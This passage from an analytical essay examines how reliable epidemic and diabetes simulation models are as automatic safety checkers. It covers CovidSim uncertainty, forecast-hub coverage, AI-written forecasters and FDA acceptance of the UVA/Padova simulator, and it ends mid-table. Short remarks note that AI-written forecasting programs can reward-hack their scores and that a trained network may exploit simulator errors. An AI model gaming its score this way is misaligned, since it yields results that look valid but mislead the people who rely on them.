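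Testing every combination of just three values for each of the 19 inputs would take more than a billion runs. Edeling's team used 3,000 per scenario. Their method starts with one run in which every input has its middle value, then tries other values of individual inputs. It fits a polynomial to the earlier runs to approximate the program's results with little computation. The method adds more runs where the polynomial predicts the new runs worst, including runs that vary important inputs together. Inputs that barely affect the result keep their middle value, which saves most of the computing time.

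The team then used Sobol indices to divide the variance of the predicted deaths among the inputs. To calculate the index for one input, fix it at some value and average the predicted deaths over all the other inputs. Repeat this for every value in its range, and see how much the average varies. In symbols, if q is the number of deaths and x is the input, the first-order Sobol index is

S = Var(E[q | x]) / Var(q).

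For example, if q = 2a + b, and a and b vary independently by the same amount, then a has an index of 0.8 and b has an index of 0.2. When the indices add up to less than one, the rest of the variance comes from inputs acting in combination.

The team studied two scenarios with all four measures in force. In the table, relative spread means the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| | Strict triggers: on above 60 weekly cases, off below 15; R0 = 2.4 | Loose triggers: on above 400, off below 300; R0 = 2.6 |
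|---|---|---|
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average relative spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification of uncertainty | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Variance due to the three leading inputs | About 50% | About 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 inputs acting separately | Just under 80% | About 90% |

The three leading inputs are the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the delay before sick people isolate, and how much social distancing reduces contacts. Researchers can measure the latent period in patients, but the other two depend on policy and on how people respond to it.

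Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths for the strict triggers. Edeling's mean was almost twice as high. The distribution also had a heavy tail, with unlikely outcomes reaching five to six times the original figure. Because infections multiply, an error that speeds up the epidemic adds more deaths than an equal error that slows it removes. A single run with best-guess inputs can therefore predict far fewer deaths than the average.

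### Why the wider interval still missed

Even the widened distributions did not capture the real deaths well. Six times 8,700 is about 52,000 deaths, for the whole of Great Britain over more than two years. England alone had reported more than 66,000 deaths by 2 December 2020, according to *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The scenario with loose triggers came closer, but the simulated epidemic took off too late in both scenarios.

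The intervals reflect uncertainty about only 19 inputs. Edeling's team held R0 and the triggers fixed within each scenario, and took the structure of the program as given. Yet R0 alone could decide whether a policy passed a safety check. Suppose a specification required demand for intensive care to stay below about 5,000 beds, the most that Great Britain could provide. With all four measures and a trigger of 400 weekly cases, Ferguson and colleagues predicted a peak of 4,900 beds if R0 was 2.4, and 5,600 if it was 2.6. A verifier would approve the policy at 2.4 and reject it at 2.6. Knock and colleagues later estimated R0 at 2.8, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 3.3. The highest value used in Report 9 was 2.6.

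There may also have been a structural error. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that the models behind British policy left out most of the differences between people in how easily they catch the virus and how many others they meet. The people most at risk tend to catch it first. Once they are immune, the epidemic slows sooner than it would in a population of identical people. If λ measures this variation, with values near 1 when people are almost identical, the share x of the population that eventually catches the virus satisfies

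x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1) × R0 × x]^(−1/(λ − 1)).

Wood and colleagues put λ at about 1.2 for models in which contact rates vary only with age. With R0 = 2.4, the formula gives 80%, close to the 81% in Report 9. With λ = 2.9, an estimate they cite for England and Scotland, it gives 44%. CovidSim is more detailed than this formula, and λ is hard to estimate during an epidemic because infections fall both when the most exposed people become immune and when everyone becomes more cautious. But varying the 19 inputs cannot add differences between people that the program leaves out.

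Quantifying only parametric uncertainty can therefore produce a high-confidence interval that misses the true value. With more computing time, Edeling's team could have located the edges of their intervals more exactly, but the intervals would have been no closer to the real death toll. The intervals also don't estimate P(not S), the chance that the model is unsound for the policy in question.

### The defence of Report 9

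Edeling's team points out that the Imperial researchers never claimed that their inputs would reproduce the deaths of the following months. The Imperial researchers' main message was that the country needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Ferguson distinguishes forecasts of the next few weeks from scenarios, which explore what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. Governments rarely do exactly what someone has modelled, so comparing a scenario with real deaths tests the model and the assumed policy together, and an error in either could cause a mismatch.

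The advice also had a wide margin for error. Under the best milder policy, projected demand for intensive care was at least eight times the supply, so the estimate could have been several times too high without changing the conclusion. If only 44% of people caught the virus and the death rate among them was unchanged, an uncontrolled epidemic would still kill about 280,000 people in Great Britain.

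Sweden's first wave is a reason for caution even about wide margins. Early in 2020 another Imperial College study predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths there if the whole population practised social distancing without a full lockdown. Sweden never imposed a full lockdown and had fewer than 6,000. Wood and colleagues call this the only first-wave test of the models' no-lockdown predictions. Swedes may have avoided one another more than the scenario assumed, but in that case the study failed to predict their behaviour. Ferguson acknowledges that epidemic models usually treat behaviour as constant unless a policy changes it, largely because nobody understands other changes in behaviour well enough to predict them.

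Ferguson still maintains that a best-efforts model is far better than none in a fast-moving crisis, and believes that the government's chief advisers understood the uncertainties. That is a reasonable standard for advice, because people can weigh advice against other evidence. An automatic checker that just compares a prediction with a limit can't do this.

### The estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths

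People can also use a model to judge a decision afterwards. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the compulsory lockdown should have come a week earlier. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

The figure came from Knock and colleagues, who also worked at Imperial College but did not use CovidSim. Their model moves groups of people, divided by age, through the stages of infection, and represents care homes and hospitals separately. They fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then reran it with an earlier lockdown. Estimated first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). That interval means 10,200 to 32,700 fewer deaths than the original 48,600, a reduction of 21% to 67%.

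Later reports of the figure left out this uncertainty. Knock and colleagues had written that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths. The Inquiry's executive summary stated that modelling had "established" a reduction of 48%, and BBC News reported in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths".

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the word "established". Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry* also found that the summary might mislead readers about which policy the model had simulated. The summary mentioned only the compulsory lockdown, but Ferguson had confirmed that the simulation also brought forward the voluntary restrictions of 16 March. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the wording was too definitive,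 but said that the conclusion rested on all the evidence and that the point about voluntary measures did not change it.

The size of the estimate depends on which measures are moved earlier. If infections double every four days, starting every measure a week earlier means starting with about 70% fewer infections, whichever measure turns the epidemic around. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a separate modelling study that also moved the voluntary measures, found 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. That reduction in deaths is above the range implied by Knock and colleagues, and over a shorter period. Bringing forward only the compulsory order could have saved far fewer lives if the voluntary measures were already working.

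Wood and colleagues argue that infections in England began to fall before the lockdown. The model of Knock and colleagues allowed the trend in contact rates to change only at 12 dates tied to government decisions. Wood and Wit replaced this with a flexible curve and corrected several other inputs, and the model then showed infections starting to fall before the lockdown. Survey data on when people with antibodies first had symptoms also pointed to an earlier peak. Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns probably made infections fall faster, but dispute that England needed one for first-wave infections to start falling.

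Others object to the Inquiry's use of the estimate. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) said the Inquiry had ignored published research on lockdowns and mortality.

### Predictions about actions nobody took

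Death counts cannot settle the dispute, because the estimate is the difference between the deaths that occurred and the deaths that would have occurred if England had locked down earlier. Nobody can observe the second number. For the same reason, nobody can measure the coverage of the interval from 15,900 to 38,400.

A good forecasting record only partly helps show that a model's scenarios are reliable. As Ferguson notes, modellers can use past forecasts to choose and improve their models, but cannot do the same with scenarios. A forecaster who extends the recent trend may be accurate for weeks without knowing anything about the effect of closing schools. Comparisons between countries offer some evidence about the effects of policies, but countries also differ in other ways.

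British advisers mainly relied on comparing models from independent groups, and nearly always asked for at least three. Such comparisons can expose one team's mistake, but not an omission all the teams share. Wood and colleagues say the models left out infections caught in hospital, which at their peak made up about 60% of serious Covid cases in Scotland.

A checker for AI actions would face the same difficulty whenever it blocked an action. If it wrongly blocked the reopening of schools, they would stay shut and the mistake would probably never be discovered. The actions it approved would produce data, but only about policies that the model had already predicted to be safe. An epidemic would also produce very little of this data. By the 3/n rule, showing that a model fails on at most 1% of such decisions takes about 300 independent trials without a failure. During a pandemic, a country makes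 only a few decisions on the scale of a lockdown, and they aren't independent because each one changes the conditions for the next.

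## Epidemic forecasts and scenarios scored against what happened

A country decides on a lockdown only a few times, but forecasters can predict hospital admissions every week in dozens of places and soon learn whether they were right. US health officials have collected flu forecasts since 2013 and Covid-19 forecasts since 2020. Researchers can use these archives to measure how often the real figure fell inside the models' uncertainty intervals, which nobody could do for CovidSim's scenarios.

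### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub is a shared archive to which many teams submit predictions in the same format before the outcome is known. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, opened one for Covid-19 in April 2020 with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By May 2022 the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

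Teams submit a range of values for each state and week. For deaths, they give 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles form a 95% prediction interval. The hub publishes an *ensemble* forecast, which is the median of all the teams' values at each quantile, so one very inaccurate team has little influence on it.

The archive's outermost quantiles are 1% and 99%, so it has no predictions about rarer outcomes. But the example specification in ARIA's founding thesis set a limit of one in 10,000.

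### Scoring an interval

Coverage alone is a poor way to rank forecasters, because anyone can reach 100% by predicting between zero and a billion deaths. Hubs therefore use the *weighted interval score*, which penalises both wide intervals and misses. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. If the outcome is y, the interval's score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval).

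With K intervals and a median forecast m, the usual form of the weighted score is

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × IS over all K intervals] / (K + ½).

Lower scores are better. Suppose a team predicts a median of 50 deaths, with a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and a 95% interval from 20 to 90, and 70 people die. The median is off by 20, which adds 10 to the sum. The 50% interval is 20 wide and misses by 10, so it scores 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 and adds 15. The 95% interval is 70 wide and contains the outcome, so it adds 1.75. Dividing the total of 26.75 by 2.5 gives a score of 10.7.

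Suppose a rival submits the same forecast but narrows the 95% interval to 35–65. With 70 deaths, the rival scores 12.3, which is worse than the cautious team's score. With 50 deaths, the rival scores 2.3 and the cautious team 2.7. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the narrower interval would score better on average as long as 70 deaths occurred less than one time in five. A model can therefore score well even if its 95% intervals miss far more than 5% of outcomes, so a certifier has to check coverage as well as the score.

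### The record for Covid-19 deaths

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 US states between April 2020 and October 2021. A simple baseline used for comparison predicted that next week would be like this week and set its intervals from past weekly changes. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from individual models, had the lowest error, 39% below the baseline's. Its 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths 90% of the time. Only two other models reached 90%, and the lowest rate was 31%.

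Some models were accurate but badly overconfident. One from the University of Southern California had 25% less error than the baseline, but its 95% intervals contained only 52% of outcomes, compared with 88% for the baseline's.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For most models, coverage hardly changed over those weeks because their prediction intervals widened with the horizon. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at 20 weeks were about three to four times those at one week. Most of the increase came from predicting too few deaths, so the models did not allow enough for new waves.

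The ensemble did worse when the trend was changing. It predicted too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. In selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes, and the shortfall was generally larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained 95% or more, but only because they were very wide.

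Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on weeks that turned out to be turning points, since a model that constantly predicts sudden changes would look good. The warning is fair for ranking models, but a certifier could avoid the problem by choosing test weeks using information available at the time, for example every week after deaths had risen by a quarter. Deaths are among the easier outcomes to forecast because they follow infections and hospital admissions by days or weeks.

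### Flu seasons since 2022

CDC's flu hub, FluSight, forecasts weekly hospital admissions. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) report how FluSight's ensemble performed over three seasons. The figures below are for states and territories.

| Season | Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | Coverage of the baseline's 95% intervals | Ensemble's error compared with the baseline's |
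|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 81.2% | 67.8% | 27% lower |
| 2023–24 | 92.1% | 86.2% | 26% lower |
| 2024–25 | 91.4% | 77.8% | 40% lower |

In 2022–23, outcomes fell outside the forecasts' 95% intervals almost four times as often as they should have. Flu came early that season and rose steeply to a peak in early December. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports, for each week, the share of states and territories where the intervals contained the actual figure. The lowest share was 29% for forecasts one week ahead and 15% for forecasts four weeks ahead.

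Those weekly figures also mean that forecasts for different states tend to fail in the same weeks. A hub can score thousands of forecasts in a season, but if one early wave makes most of the country's forecasts fail in the same week, those failures are closer to one failed trial than to dozens of independent ones. A seasonal average of 92% would badly mislead a checker that had to approve an action during such a week.

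The pattern continued over the next two seasons. In 2023–24 the ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models compared with it, but forecasts had their lowest coverage at the national peak in the last week of December, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. The 2024–25 season had several peaks. The *season summary 2025* from Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi forecasting group found that errors at the peak were about twice those before or after it, and that most models' intervals were too narrow. Covid-19 forecasts that winter had better coverage than flu forecasts but also tended to be overconfident. No single model scored better than the Covid-19 ensemble.

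European results are similar. RespiCast, the European hub, combined forecasts of flu-like and other acute respiratory illness for 26 countries over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. Its ensemble beat the baseline in most countries and weeks, but *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) found that its intervals tended to be too narrow. In England, 90% intervals often contained close to 90% of outcomes in 2024–25. The flu intervals usually contained more than that, but *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that their coverage fell in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

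For 2025–26, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) reports that forecasts were again less accurate when admissions changed quickly. That week's ensemble predicted between 4,100 and 24,000 admissions nationally for the week ending 28 February. A checker could not use that range to approve a plan that is safe only if admissions stay below 15,000, even though the range may well contain the actual number.

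Frutos and colleagues tried six ways of giving more weight to the teams that had done best lately, and none was consistently better across seasons. In 2022–23 the best of them raised coverage for the states from 81% to 88%, but for national admissions that year, the three that used a weighted mean had two to four times the error of the plain median. Performance over the last few weeks is of limited use when the epidemic is about to change direction, because different models may do well afterwards. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention's FluSight* found that no type of model was consistently best over ten flu seasons, though the ensemble was near the top every year.

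### Scenarios that last about five months

Forecasts for later months depend on things that no weekly model contains, such as a new variant of the virus. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, therefore asks teams to project what would happen over 3 to 24 months under stated assumptions. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, each round normally varies two influences on the epidemic. For example, a round could combine fast or slow vaccination with the presence or absence of a new variant, giving four scenarios. Every team projects all the scenarios in a round.

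Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared each scenario's assumptions with later events to separate errors in the assumptions from errors in the models. The assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until unexpected variants made them wrong. While the assumptions held, the ensemble's prediction intervals contained the observed outcomes about as often as stated.

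This is encouraging for a conditional guarantee, such as a certificate for reopening schools that applies only while no new variant is spreading. Laboratories that sequence virus samples could act as the runtime monitor. But the risk limit would also have to allow for a variant arriving before the action's effects are over, because reopening schools can set off infections that continue for weeks after the monitor detects a variant and the schools close again. If the assumptions fail at a constant rate, after 22 weeks on average, the chance that they fail is 17% within four weeks and 42% within twelve.

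### Why early data cannot date the peak

The difficulty at turning points follows partly from the mathematics of epidemics. In the simplest standard model, S is the share of people who can still catch the virus and I is the share who are infectious. Infectious people infect others at rate β and recover at rate γ, so

dI/dt = (βS − γ) × I.

The epidemic peaks when βS has fallen to γ. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible and S is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate β − γ. The difference between β and γ can be estimated from case counts at this stage, but their separate values cannot, so these counts don't determine the height of the peak, which depends on the ratio of β to γ.

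Suppose infections double every four days. That growth fits both an infection that lasts eight days with an R0 of 2.4 and one that lasts four days with an R0 of 1.7. The two curves look the same at first, but if nobody changes their behaviour, about 22% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and 10% in the second. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by studying how long individual patients stay infectious.

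Changes in behaviour are harder to deal with, because they lower β while the epidemic is growing. Suppose infections are growing by 17.5% a day (again a doubling about every four days) and the growth rate is falling steadily by 4 percentage points a week. Infections will peak when the growth rate reaches zero, after about 31 days. But if the measured slowdown could be wrong by one percentage point a week either way, the peak could come after 25 days or after 41. Daily infections would have grown about 9-fold by the earlier peak and 36-fold by the later one.

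The date of the peak is so uncertain because the forecaster has to divide by the slowdown in growth, a small number that is itself the difference between two noisy growth rates. More testing would measure the slowdown better, but it wouldn't show whether people will keep becoming more cautious at the same pace. For a decision that has to be made now, that uncertainty is irreducible model error. The estimate improves as the peak approaches, but that leaves less time to act on it.

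Forecasting is also harder when there are few patients, because chance matters more. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* found that California flu seasons with more hospital admissions scored higher on a statistical measure of predictability. This suggests that small outbreaks are harder to predict, although that is when officials would most like a reliable forecast.

### Forecasts that change what people do

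Cramer and colleagues also mention the difficulty that a forecast can affect the epidemic it describes. Suppose a city would have 1,000 hospital admissions next week if nobody reacted, and that publishing a forecast makes people cautious enough to prevent one admission for every two forecast. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 500 admissions and looks badly wrong. A forecast of 667 comes true, since 1,000 minus half of 667 is about 667. To find this number, the forecaster must know how strongly people will react.

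When policy depends on a forecast, sometimes no single number can come true. Suppose a city would have 1,000 hospital admissions with its bars open and 300 with them closed, and it closes them whenever the forecast exceeds 800. Any forecast above 800 would therefore be followed by 300 admissions, and any other forecast by 1,000. A scenario avoids this problem by stating the policy in advance, but it predicts only what happens under that policy.

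The hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most made assumptions about these changes. Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. Certification could also change behaviour. If officials announce that a checker has found reopening safe, people may take fewer precautions than the model assumed, which would make the certificate less reliable.

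### Forecasting models written by AI

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that can write epidemic forecasting models. A language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and a search procedure selects which program the language model should rewrite next. For each forecast date in the 2024–25 season, the system picked a program using data from the preceding six weeks. Its average weighted interval score for Covid-19 admissions was 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble. In a separate test on three forecast dates, 14 strategies beat the ensemble, and 10 of those were hybrids of two existing methods.

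But the comparison was unfair to the ensemble. Hospitals often report late, and officials later correct the figures. The hub's teams had worked from provisional figures, while Google's test gave its system the corrected figures available in May 2025. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained Google's forecasts and sorted them by how much the latest figure available to the hub's teams had later changed. Google's system had no advantage where the figure had changed by 1% or less, but its error was 31% lower than the ensemble's where the figure had changed by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total gain.

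Bracher and Funk conclude that the reported 11% improvement came from this leak, and that matching the ensemble was still impressive. Delphi's experience supports them. When the group gave one of its own flu models the corrected data and changed nothing else, the error fell by about 20%. Anyone who validates a world model on corrected historical data could make the same mistake, because a checker will have only the figures available on the day of the decision.

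Google then entered a revised system in the live hubs for the 2025–26 season, where nobody could have seen the corrected data. It combined many AI-written models instead of choosing one. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that it matched or beat CDC's ensembles for flu, Covid-19 and RSV (a common respiratory virus). Bracher and Funk add that it topped the leaderboards for all three. It worked for RSV even though there was little past data. So AI can produce forecasts at least as accurate on average as those of dozens of expert teams, with far less human work.

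Martinson and colleagues also had to guard against reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing the task as intended. In their retrospective tests, they prevented it by measuring errors on a logarithmic scale. Reward hacking is another instance of Goodhart's law, and it is likely to recur in some form whenever an AI system writes the world model.

It is much less clear whether AI has improved coverage in unusual periods. A good average score doesn't show good coverage, because accurate models can still be overconfident, as the Covid-19 models showed. Another AI approach forecasts the coming weeks of a flu season by adapting a method for filling in missing parts of images. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that the approach's 90% intervals contained only 71.7% of outcomes in 2023–24, when it ranked near the bottom of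 the live hub. After changes to the training data and the algorithm, it was among the top models in 2024–25, so developers can improve such systems quickly.

Google's flu model was one of the 37 in CDC's ensemble of February 2026. The ensemble again lost accuracy that season when admissions changed quickly, but one model has little effect on a median of 37, so this is weak evidence of how Google's own intervals performed. Measuring that would require scoring them around turning points over several seasons. The live test covers one season, in which many states reached turning points at about the same time. An AI system can write and test hundreds of candidate models within days, but each winter adds only one new season to test them on.

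## The diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal tests

People with type 1 diabetes eat several times a day and can see within hours how each meal and insulin dose affected their blood glucose, whereas flu forecasters get only one new season a year. The pancreas of someone with type 1 diabetes stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood. An *artificial pancreas* replaces the insulin automatically, using a sensor under the skin to measure glucose and a control program to calculate how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and heart over the years. Too much lowers glucose and can be dangerous within an hour, because the brain runs on glucose and can store only a few minutes' supply. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

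In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that developers could test insulin-control programs on simulated patients instead of animals. The simulator, called UVA/Padova, came from the universities of Virginia and Padua. Few biological models have come as close to serving as a safety check on an algorithm that could harm people.

### How the simulator works

The simulator tracks two pools of glucose. P is the glucose in the blood and in organs that exchange it quickly, and T is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. In simplified notation, the equations that Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, set out are

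dP/dt = liver output + meal − brain use − loss in urine − k₁ × P + k₂ × T

dT/dt = k₁ × P − k₂ × T − uptake.

The constants k₁ and k₂ govern how fast glucose moves between the pools. Insulin lowers the liver's output and raises uptake by the tissues, which follows

uptake = (a + b × X) × T / (c + T).

X is the delayed effect of insulin, which moves gradually towards the current excess of insulin over its resting level. The fraction makes uptake level off as T rises. When T equals c, uptake is at half its maximum, and doubling T raises it only to two thirds. Injected insulin also passes through two more compartments under the skin before it reaches the blood. A controller's doses therefore take effect after a lag, and it can't remove insulin that has already been injected.

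The model has 26 adjustable parameters, and a virtual patient is one set of values for them. The first version had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Their values came from a study of 204 people without diabetes, who ate a meal containing one chemically labelled form of glucose while researchers infused two others into a vein. The labels let researchers estimate separately how much glucose came from the food and from the liver, and how much the tissues took up. Blood glucose alone could not have shown this, since many combinations of production and uptake give the same curve.

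No comparable data existed for people with type 1 diabetes, so the developers kept the spread and correlations found in healthy adults and shifted some of the averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose output. They produced the virtual children and adolescents by shifting the averages again.

The simulator also models the hardware, including sensor errors. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) point out in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* that one wrong sensor reading tends to be followed by another, so adding independent random noise to each reading would be unrealistic. They compared their simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. The two distributions were close even at the extremes, with 1.8% of the real errors and 2.2% of the simulated ones above 30 mg/dL.

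### What FDA accepted in 2008

The FDA accepted the simulator on 18 January 2008, according to Cobelli (2022), one of its developers. Three months later the agency allowed a first human trial of a controller whose only safety tests had been simulations. The University of Virginia announced that this had cut development time from several years to six months.

FDA accepted simulation only as a replacement for the animal tests that normally come before the first human trial of an insulin controller. The acceptance did not clear any controller for sale, and human trials still had to follow. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients, and that it would be premature to describe the simulator as having an FDA approval label. Dalla Man and colleagues add that FDA accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor for a single meal only.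 Users could simulate a week of meals, but the results would not have been realistic.

Within those limits, the case for simulation was good. A trial on a few animals shows little of the variation between patients, and some failures are too dangerous to test on anyone. In one simulated accident, a pump jams at its maximum rate and empties all 300 units of insulin into a patient whose glucose is steady at 110 mg/dL. In a virtual patient who is unusually sensitive to insulin, glucose falls to 90 mg/dL after 27.5 minutes and to 70 after 37.5. An alarm set at 90 would give that patient ten minutes before glucose reached 70, while a patient with low sensitivity would have about half an hour.

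The human trials went well. In the first multinational study, automatic control reduced night-time episodes of low glucose from 23 to 5 and raised time in the overnight target range from 64% to 78% (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010, *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus*). These results are good evidence for the controller but only indirect evidence for the simulator, because a controller that responds to glucose readings from a sensor can correct for many errors in the model used to design it.

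### The first version missed low glucose

Before 2008, the developers had checked that their virtual patients could reproduce several kinds of clinical data, including moderately low glucose that doctors had deliberately induced. But nobody had yet validated the simulator against patients in a clinical trial, according to Visentin's doctoral thesis from Padua, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (2016).

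Visentin used data from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes who each spent two days in hospital and ate dinner and breakfast each time. That gave 96 records of glucose after a meal. For each record, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin as the real patient and kept the one whose glucose curve best matched the patient's.

| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
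| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 157 | 156 | 157 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Low readings matched accurately or with a harmless error | – | 41% | 86% |

Both versions matched the patients' average glucose almost exactly. But the 2008 version, on which the FDA had based its decision, produced only about half as many low-glucose episodes as the patients had. A safety check that counted such episodes would have greatly underestimated the risk, and comparing average glucose would not have revealed the problem.

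The test was also lenient, because Visentin chose each virtual patient after seeing the outcome. If every virtual adult had an independent 3% chance of fitting a record by luck, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 100 would fit. The 2008 version still missed many episodes, which suggests that its equations were at fault and not just the values in them.

Dalla Man and colleagues found that the 2008 equations left out a structural feature of low blood glucose: when glucose falls below a certain level, insulin's effect on uptake becomes stronger, which speeds up the fall. The 2013 version multiplies insulin's effect by an extra factor that grows as glucose drops below the patient's normal level and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. It also adds glucagon, the hormone that makes the liver release glucose when levels fall too low. The revised model spends more time at low glucose than the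 patients did, which is the safer direction for an error, but it still produces slightly too few low-glucose episodes.

The simulated pump failure is also in doubt, because it was run on the 2008 version, which lacks this effect. A real patient's glucose might fall from 90 to 70 mg/dL in less than ten minutes. The early trials did not rely on such figures alone, because they took place in clinics, where staff could step in.

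### From one meal to a whole day

Visentin's comparison also showed that no single virtual patient could match the same real person's data from both dinner and breakfast. The simulator kept each virtual patient's parameters fixed all day, although a real person's parameters change.

To find out what changes, Visentin fitted the model to 47 patients who had each spent three 23-hour periods in hospital. The model fitted well only when the speed of food absorption varied between meals and insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly the body responds to a given amount of insulin, also differed between breakfast and the later meals. A separate study of 20 patients, again with labelled glucose, found lower sensitivity at breakfast on average, but patients varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin sorted these patients into seven daily patterns and assigned each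 virtual patient to one of them.

*The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that includes these patterns and the rise in glucose that many patients have before dawn. The simulator's developers say this extends its valid range from a single meal to a single day. The seven patterns were drawn from 20 people, about three per pattern, which is a small sample.

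Insulin sensitivity also changes from day to day. In *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* (2023), the simulator multiplies each virtual patient's sensitivity at each meal by a random factor with a standard deviation of 20%. The factor stays within 40% of normal about 95% of the time, so at three meals a day it goes outside that range roughly once a week. The factors are assumed to follow a bell curve, which may not hold for a patient with a fever.

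Later work has added long-acting insulins, but *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* noted in 2022 that the simulator still left out physical activity, which can lower glucose sharply. Visentin had to remove the exercise sessions from the hospital data for the same reason. Certifying a controller for a patient who goes running would require a different model, or a rule that keeps doses low before and after exercise.

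The simulator remains in wide use. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a review by Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites a report from the simulator's developers that six control algorithms have gone on to clinical practice and that two of these are cleared in both the United States and Europe. Researchers also use the simulator to personalise treatment. In a randomised trial with 72 patients, software replayed each patient's glucose, insulin and meal records to adjust the pump's settings every two weeks. Patients who could try out changes on a simulation of themselves spent more time in the target glucose range.

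Some users now claim more for the simulator than its developers did. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) describes UVA/Padova as approved by FDA and highly reliable. It tests a controller based partly on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. The test ran in Simglucose, an open-source program that reimplements the simulator. But FDA accepted particular versions of the simulator for a particular purpose, and that acceptance does not automatically extend to another program. Like any optimiser, a network trained this way may also exploit errors in the equations, such as an underestimate of insulin's effect at low glucose.

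### How regulators decide how much evidence a model needs

The FDA's 2008 decision came a decade before there was any general procedure for judging such models. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published one for medical devices, the V&V 40 ("verification and validation") standard. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on that standard.

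Under both documents, a model is credible only for a stated context of use. A developer first writes down the question that a decision has to answer and what the model will contribute to the answer. The developer then judges how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence (the model's *influence*) and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Together these determine the *model risk*. The higher the risk, the more thorough the testing has to be.

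Nobody applied this procedure to the insulin controllers in 2008. The table shows the results of applying it now, both to the use that FDA accepted and to a more ambitious one that it did not.

| Step | Starting a supervised trial | Sending patients home on the strength of simulation alone |
|---|---|---|
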